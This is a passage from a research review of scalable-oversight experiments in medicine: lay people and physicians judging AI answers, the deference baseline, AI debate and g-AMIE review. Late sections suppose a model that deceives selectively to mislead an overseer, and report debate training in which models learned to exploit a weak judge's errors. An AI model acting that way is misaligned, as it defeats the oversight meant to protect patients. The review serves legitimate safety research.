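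Recchia and colleagues do not report accuracy for surgery alone. Each of the 192 participants answered one surgery question, so the score would have had a margin of error of about six percentage points. The model would have been wrong in only about 48 of those cases, far too few to estimate precisely how often lay people catch surgical mistakes.

### Twenty minutes of web search

Participants in the first study could not check what the model told them. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions, 12 of them on surgery, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, gave a second probability, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a third. They were not allowed to use other AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions in each subject.

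Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 generated to help them check its answer. For Lojban, for example, a question might prompt them to look up the exact meaning of a verb.

Participants averaged 74 per cent without the guidance and 73 per cent with it, so neither group beat the model. For the later recruits, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, a much more direct incentive than in the first study, but these recruits also scored close to 75 per cent.

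Worse, searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the argument. For example, a model might recommend the wrong operation but describe it accurately. Looking up the operation would confirm the description, but not that the patient needs it.

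Misleading search results could have had a similar effect without any bias. Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their results might have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper gives only their overall scores. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 87.5 and 89.6 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. With only ten people, the margin of error on the average is around eight points. Even so, people with a search engine seem to have been about as good as the model on these questions, so the experiment barely met the sandwiching condition.

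Recchia and colleagues had experts review the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Every list contained at least one suggestion that could help a non-expert find the right answer, but the experts thought that only 28 of the 72 suggestions would help. They judged 10 of the 18 suggestions on surgery useful, compared with 18 of 54 in the other subjects. The surgery result is the study's only one for medicine alone, and it covers just three questions. Different experts reviewed different subjects, so the surgical reviewers may have been more lenient.

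People who had the guidance moved less towards GPT-4's correct answers than people without it, but no less towards its wrong answers. The guidance seems to have made them doubt correct answers without helping them recognise wrong ones.

Medical experience made no clear difference, but only a quarter of the questions were medical, so even a substantial advantage on those could easily have gone unnoticed in the average. Sixteen people across the whole study, including the ten who worked without AI, had worked in medicine or were studying it.

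The researchers also trained GPT-4o to imitate the two most successful participants, using 72 records of their searches. They then had it generate similar research for 362 other questions, including 222 from Adversarial MedQA. This was no better than asking GPT-4o for the answer directly.

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Their results agree with a review they cite of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In that review, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

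### The condition for beating deference

A little algebra shows why this baseline is so hard to beat. Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Let a be the share of its right answers that the overseer accepts, and r the share of its wrong answers that the overseer rejects. If there are only two options, an overseer who rejects a wrong answer automatically chooses the right one. The overseer's accuracy is therefore

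pa + (1 − p)r.

An overseer who accepts everything scores p. To do better, an overseer needs pa + (1 − p)r > p. Moving pa to the other side gives (1 − p)r > p(1 − a), and dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − a) gives

r / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p).

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct answers the model gives for each wrong one. In other words, more than half of the answers the overseer rejects must be wrong.

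In the first of the two studies, r was 0.375. The overall accuracy of 71 per cent then implies that participants ended up with the right answer in about 82 per cent of the cases where the model's original answer was right (a ≈ 0.82). The ratio is 0.375 / 0.18, or about 2.1, below the 3 they needed. They correctly departed from the model's original answer 72 times and wrongly did so about 103 times.

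The table shows how the requirement changes as models improve. The third column applies to an overseer who catches half of the model's mistakes. The last column gives the accuracy of an overseer with the same acceptance and rejection rates as the participants in that study.

| Model's accuracy (the deference baseline) | Ratio needed | Right answers she can reject before doing worse than deference | Accuracy with a = 0.82, r = 0.375 |
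|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 78% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 80% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 82% |

A model with 95 per cent accuracy gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong. An overseer who catches 25 of the mistakes will still do worse than one who accepts every answer if she also rejects more than 25 of the right ones. Most lay people could not catch half the mistakes in answers about surgery while rejecting so few right ones.

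In ordinary consultancy, shown in the first row, an overseer with the same two rates would score 60 per cent, ten points more than if she always agreed. She would therefore seem to succeed at oversight in consultancy and fail in open consultancy. In practice her rates would probably change too, because people who hear that a model is right half the time are likely to trust it less.

Questions with more than two options are harder still, because an overseer who rejects a wrong answer must then pick the right one. If she rejects half of the model's mistakes and then picks the right alternative two-thirds of the time, the effective value of r is one third.

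The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls to p / ((1 − p)k). If k is 3, as in the earlier example of missed arteritis and unnecessary steroids, the required ratio is only 1 for a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. The participants would have passed easily and reduced the total harm, even though they lowered the accuracy. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, they would need a ratio of 6.3 and fail again.

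### Lay people with symptoms to describe

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on lay people who use chatbots for medical questions, though the experiment was not about oversight. In it, 1,298 British adults were asked to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as that of a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered.

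Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Each group had between 301 and 343 people. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

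When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

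Some of the loss occurred because users told the models too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when given the full scenario.

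An even larger loss came afterwards, as a relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

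The task in the Oxford trial only partly resembled oversight. Participants chose among a model's suggestions, as an overseer might, but they also had information that the model lacked and had to decide what to pass on. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the overseer and the model were given the same question, and the overseer had a definite answer to accept or reject. A poor result in the Oxford trial could mean that participants judged the advice badly, or that they didn't give the model the information it needed.

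This also makes the deference baseline harder to define. The models achieved 94.9 per cent when given a complete description, so no participant could have matched that figure just by accepting all the model's answers. Even similar descriptions could lead to different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in almost the same words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

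Some participants tried to check the models. One apparently withheld a symptom to see whether the model's suggestion would fit it, which is a sensible test for anyone who knows more about the patient than the model does. Two others seem to have judged the model by its manner, as they might judge a person, and one of them said it seemed "pretty confident".

The trial is a limited guide to current systems because its three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The reference answers are also doctors' opinions about invented patients, so no test result could settle a disagreement. When Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient, these simulated users scored higher than real ones, and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do. Oversight experiments that use a weak model in place of a lay overseer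 may have the same problem, especially if the protocol depends on what the overseer chooses to ask.

*But it sounded confident* (2026) describes a task closer to oversight, in which participants read accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot and decided whether to trust it. They generally trusted the accurate advice and often, but not always, recognised the inaccurate advice as wrong. A tentative tone made little difference, because people tended to see the chatbot as confident however the researchers worded its advice. Disclaimers did not reliably prompt them to seek a second opinion.

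*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a less reassuring study from MIT, in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. The two findings are compatible, since people can trust bad advice less than good advice and still trust it too much. Whether they would do better than people who always defer to the chatbot depends on how often they also reject good advice and how often the chatbot is right in ordinary use.

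## Two models arguing before a judge

The lay people who questioned a single model about surgery, law and Lojban had to find the weak points in its answers themselves, and they caught about one in five of its mistakes. In debate, a second model looks for the weak points. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One model can win only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

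### Which medical lies are easy to refute

Whether that claim holds depends on the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

Medicine has questions of both kinds. Suppose a debater in the arteritis case claims that the woman's blood test was normal. Its opponent can quote the result from her file, and a judge with no medical training can see who is right. If a debater claims that a drug prevents heart attacks, the opponent can cite a large randomised trial in which it didn't, and the judge can look up the trial's conclusion.

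A clever debater would avoid lies like these. To defend neuralgia, it could truthfully say that the condition is more common in older people. It would mislead only by giving this fact too much weight, and a lay judge doesn't know how much it deserves.

Debate is even harder to apply to diagnosis by pattern recognition. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance but struggle to say how it differs from a harmless mole. As Recchia and colleagues warned, debate could then favour the answer that is easier to defend. One remedy might be to let debaters show the judge similar images with known biopsy results, so the judge can compare them directly.

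Long arguments cause a different problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can only guess where the false step is. A medical example might be a drug dose worked out through twenty steps of kidney physiology. The honest debater may know the dose is wrong but not be able to show the judge which step is wrong.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

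*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommended testing debate on questions where judges have strong but inaccurate beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tried this. It seems to be the only published experiment where people judged full AI debates on a health topic.

The researchers used 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones.

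Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, the judge heard from only one copy. Under both protocols, the models could cite reference sources. Afterwards the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and they lasted about 11 minutes on average.

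| Percentage correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points over the judges' own first answers, among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are the gaps between final scores under debate and under consultancy. The gaps differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. A statistical test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive.

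Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer. In these cases, mainstream judges switched to the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for those who started out right in debates, where someone also always argues for the wrong side.

Across both groups, judges ended with the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions where the consultant defended it and 37 per cent of sessions where the consultant defended the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues found almost the same rates (82 and 37.5 per cent) with a different model and different subjects. Lay people who hear only one side seem easy to mislead on many topics.

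Judges were also less overconfident after a debate. When their confidence is treated as a probability, its average squared error was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always gave 50 per cent would score 0.25, so after debates the judges did only slightly better than this baseline, and after consultancy they did worse.

The experiment is weaker evidence about strong wrong beliefs than its design suggests. The sceptics' first answers were right almost as often as the mainstream judges', so a person's general attitude to COVID-19 did little to predict whether they were wrong on a particular claim. Judges' confidence in their first answers is a better way to identify strong wrong beliefs. Debate corrected 62 per cent of the wrong first answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33 per cent of those they had given with high confidence.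 Consultancy corrected 42 per cent of the high-confidence errors, though its difference from debate could be due to chance.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy but not with open consultancy. Judges might have done even better by asking GPT-4o for its own answer and accepting it.

Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent after debates, about the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it a persona based on one of those judges, including their age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, its score rose to 78.5 per cent. The debaters knew the persona in that version, but the score was still 77.3 per cent when they didn't, so tailoring the arguments to the judge made little difference.

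It isn't clear why a persona would help. It didn't make the model judge much like the person it was based on. The two agreed on only 66 per cent of verdicts after debates, and judges with their levels of accuracy would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The judge, GPT-4o, was also the same model as the debaters, and it had probably seen much of the research on COVID-19 in training. The 78.5 per cent is therefore poor evidence that a weaker model could replace a human overseer.

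### Ten unfamiliar topics

A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people on subjects they knew less about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Across five experiments, 507 people took part, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

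Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the main debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent in the consultancy group. Those percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the difference between the final scores is within the margin of error, and 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, and a group that guesses badly the first time tends to do better the second time without any help.

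Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with models. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, it rose from 48 to 59 per cent. This gain is smaller than the headline gain but better supported, and it is similar to the seven-point gain in the COVID-19 experiment.

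Confidence was more useful here than in the COVID-19 study. In a pooled analysis, 61 per cent of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A medical protocol could therefore send the less confident verdicts to a specialist.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though this drop may have been due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the models already had most of these facts. They also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind.

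Either way, experimenters can't assume that a cheap model will respond to a debate as a lay person would. The results from human judges are also limited. The researchers wrote simple statements without having experts in each field check them, and judges only had to choose between two sentences, whereas diagnosing a patient usually takes several steps of reasoning.

### When debate beats simply asking

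In early experiments on reading comprehension, the debaters could see a long text, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Kenton and colleagues recount that debates of one or two turns did not help judges much. Longer debates between skilled people did, but GPT-4 was not yet good enough to replace the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later reported that human judges were more accurate, and better able to tell when they were right, after debates between models than after consultancy.

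Kenton and colleagues then tested model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but this was an easy comparison, as they acknowledge, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Having the judge answer alone was a tougher comparison. Debate beat it when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but not when the judge could read the whole text. On tasks without a hidden text, debate had a small advantage at best.

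The COVID-19 debates resembled the hidden-text tasks because the debaters had articles to cite. But the consultants had the same sources and didn't help judges overall, so access to information can't explain the whole benefit of debate, and having an opponent seems to have mattered too.

Most medical oversight is closer to the tasks without a hidden text, because the judge usually lacks expertise. This gap is hard to imitate with models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that hiding information leaves a judge's reasoning intact, whereas a much weaker model may be unable to follow the arguments at all. A lay person judging a medical debate can reason well but lacks medical knowledge, which is probably closer to the position of people supervising a superhuman system.

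*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the clearest account of when an opponent helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. This was compared with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

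Two conditions distinguished the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was from the solution alone, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in no more than 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. There were only five pairings, so these conditions are still just a plausible hypothesis.

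A strong medical model would easily satisfy the first condition with a lay judge, but the second is harder. A lay person can check that a blood result is in the file but often can't check what it implies. Experimenters could measure both conditions in a pilot, using the answers in *FindTheFlaws* whose errors experts have marked. They might also save time by leaving out the rebuttals, because in the code and logic experiments the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds rarely changed the verdict.

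### Medical models that confer

No published experiment seems to have had people judge a full debate between models about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Recchia and colleagues came close when they showed lay people one short argument for each answer to a surgery question. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed, but no second model argued the other side.

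In many medical systems, models argue with each other, and researchers often call this debate too. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), for example, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played three doctors discussing a case. Teams that mixed models from different companies made better diagnoses than teams with models from a single company, because they found correct answers that the single-company teams missed.

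Such systems test whether a group of models can find the right answer when all of them are trying to, whereas an oversight experiment tests whether a less knowledgeable judge can recognise the right answer when one of the models may be trying to mislead. A team of three excellent diagnosticians could score very well without showing whether a judge can do this. The discussion may also contribute little to the gain in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cite a study of reasoning problems in which debate did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

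### Models told to be wrong

Most debate experiments assign one side the wrong answer, which today's models may defend badly because they are trained to be truthful. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because they expected the two sides might otherwise come to argue the same position in different words.

A model may also argue less convincingly for a wrong answer it was assigned than for one it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, but that their arguments against their own views received higher ratings for quality. Experimenters who checked only argument quality might therefore wrongly conclude that the dishonest side had been persuasive enough for a fair test.

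Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, where one model argues unopposed, the judge was just as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much more accurate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, and slightly less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also avoided assigning models to lie. They had pairs of models answer difficult multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. Some of the questions came from a collection that draws on MedQA, but there are no separate medical results. After a debate in which each model defended its own answer, weak model judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They were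 right 57.0 per cent of the time when they instead read arguments that the models had written without seeing each other's.

The best result was 62.1 per cent, when the models worked together to settle their disagreement. But always accepting the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6 per cent. The judge contributed almost nothing to the collaborative version. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest, and warn that the two may agree on a wrong answer. If both models settled on neuralgia, this judge would almost certainly approve it.

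A model that deceives by choice would be a harder opponent than one that is sincerely mistaken, because it would know the truth and could decide when to lie. In a hospital, it might answer honestly about 99 patients and mislead the judge about the hundredth, whose diagnosis no biopsy will check. It could pick a wrong answer close to the right one and rely on the trust it had earned. An experimenter who assigns lies at random will rarely produce such a case, and a judge who knows that one side is always wrong will be more suspicious than a busy doctor. Carro and colleagues say of their own results that experiments with assigned positions measure how well debate works in an average case, not the worst one.

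Training debaters brings experiments closer to the real danger, because a model can then discover what persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested training in which a weaker model judges a model's answers. (RLAIF is a variant of RLHF in which an AI system gives the feedback.) Trained on mathematics without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its real performance suffered. With a critic, the judge remained accurate and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But the researchers warn that the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead unless training limits what it can do.

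They could detect the exploitation because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. In medicine, case records with a confirmed diagnosis could provide the same kind of check. Debaters would train on the verdicts of a weaker judge who never sees the diagnoses, and the researchers would use the diagnoses only to measure whether the judge approved more wrong answers as training went on.

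## Physicians as overseers

Physicians have far more medical knowledge to check a model against than the lay people in the earlier experiments did. Plans to keep a doctor in charge of medical AI assume that doctors will use that knowledge to catch the model's mistakes.

Most trials of physicians with AI don't directly test how well physicians oversee a model, because the physician's task is to use it. She diagnoses a case, may consult a chatbot, and gets a score for her own answer. She can do well while ignoring the chatbot, and so without overseeing anything. In an oversight task, she receives the model's work and has to approve, change or reject it.

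### Physicians with a chatbot available

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested physicians' use of GPT-4. It gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. A random half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference sources. For each case, every physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer.

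Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians would have scored much higher by submitting its answers unchanged.

However, many of the physicians may never have seen an answer that good. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 used such tools less than once a month, if at all. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness, which is easier for a model than for a doctor with ten minutes per case. The 92 per cent figure is based on only 18 answers, and the model's lead over physicians without AI could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of the usual explanations for the physicians' poor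 use of GPT-4, such as bad prompts or a habit of dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

The same group ran a second trial on treatment and other decisions that can have several reasonable answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians worked on five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Expert panels had agreed on which answers deserved credit. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent and those without it scored 35.7 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

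This looks like a better result for the partnership, but it is weak evidence about oversight. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so a physician could have copied every GPT-4 suggestion, good or bad, without losing points. Longer answers also had more chances to earn credit, as Goh's team acknowledges. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. They may have used the time to think about the patient's circumstances, as the researchers suggest, or to read and copy more text.

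### Errors planted in the advice

Researchers can test whether physicians notice bad advice only if they know which advice is bad, so *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) used deliberate errors. The trial took place in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

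The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1 per cent in the group given some advice with planted errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9 and 73.3 per cent. The effect on the altered cases was probably about twice as large, because half of the second group's advice was also sound. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, their first choice was right about 62 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. The researchers' adjusted figures imply about 54 per cent. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these correct diagnoses came from physicians who never saw the errors.

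The researchers attribute the gap between the groups to automation bias. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. If unaided physicians would also have been right 62 per cent of the time on those three cases, the bad advice did them no harm.

These physicians ended up with a wrong answer about 9.5 per cent of the time when the advice was right, and with a right answer 54 to 62 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The second rate is about six times the first, so at these rates the physicians would beat the deference baseline if the model were right less than about 85 per cent of the time, and would make a more accurate model's answers worse.

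A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, which averaged ratings by three models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

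This is encouraging, but the physicians may have become better critics or may just have followed the traffic light. To find out, the researchers would have to compare them with a physician who always follows the light. Other models may also find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones. In the Polish primary care study, all five AI systems missed the same eight diagnoses, and the light would probably have been green on cases like those.

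In both trials, the physicians' formal task was to use the model, and they did not have to give a verdict on its advice. But the planted errors did test whether they could reach the right answer when the model was wrong, which an overseer needs to be able to do. Neither trial shows whether courses on AI improve that ability, because every participant had taken one.

### Whether expertise protects

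The most direct comparison between levels of medical training is a dermatology study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department, reports that the explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations would improve lay people's accuracy overall only if the AI were right more than about 62 per cent of the time.

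The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas others treat it as part of the evidence. So medical training seems to make people harder to mislead, at least about skin conditions that a primary care physician would recognise.

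An overseer has to accept good advice as well as resist bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased model output removed much of the benefit. The specialists may have had nothing to learn from the model, or they may have ignored suggestions that would have helped them.

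The form of the advice may matter as well. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on diagnosing 20 difficult cases from scans. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. The gains from the other two, 5.0 and 2.5 points, could be due to chance.

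When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave the same wrong answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw the model's reasoning did so about 30 per cent of the time, and those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25 to 31 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

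The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the three formats did not contain the same advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave one diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65 per cent. The formats were therefore wrong on different cases, some of which may have misled radiologists even without GPT-4's advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 94.0 per cent and those who saw the list scored 95.8 per cent. This suggests that much of the advantage of the step-by-step format probably came from its more accurate advice.

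### A physician who reviews the model's work later

Google's g-AMIE study, by Vedadi and colleagues, is much closer to oversight. AMIE is a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, and the "g" stands for guardrails. In the study, actors played the patients in 60 consultations.

First, g-AMIE interviews the patient by text. It collects the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It is not allowed to share individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient. A second AI agent screens every reply for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times. If a patient asks whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE tells her that it can't discuss specific possibilities.

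The system then drafts a message to the patient and a note in a common medical format that covers the patient's account, measurable findings, an assessment with the likely diagnoses, and a plan. A physician reviews all this later, on a screen that shows the full conversation beside the note. She can edit any part of the draft, and must then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The delay is meant to avoid tying up a physician for the whole conversation, as live supervision would.

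Two groups of clinicians did the same interviews and wrote the same kind of notes under the same rule. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the work without knowing who or what had produced it, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Another 19 independent physicians rated the notes as they stood before and after the review.

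| Percentage of consultations | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated grader) | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
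| Reviewed consultation rated favourably overall | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

The combination of g-AMIE and a reviewer did best, but most of that performance seems to come from g-AMIE. The raters saw each note before and after the edits, so the unedited note serves as a baseline for what would have happened if the reviewers had always deferred to g-AMIE. The reviewers did not beat this baseline on diagnosis. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, and a split this uneven would arise by chance only about one time in 20. Edits also tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, though they improved its follow-up advice.

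Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of this, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one. The same physicians improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often. Physicians who edited responses from OpenAI's newer models on HealthBench had also added almost nothing, so it is plausible that experienced physicians can improve work weaker than their own but not work that is already better.

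The reviewing physicians did better with plain errors of fact. In one case, g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder too low among the possible diagnoses. Mistakes like this were about as common in the clinicians' notes, and Vedadi's team reports that reviewers consistently corrected them. Reviewers could check the note against the conversation on the same screen, but they had no similar record for checking whether the diagnosis was right.

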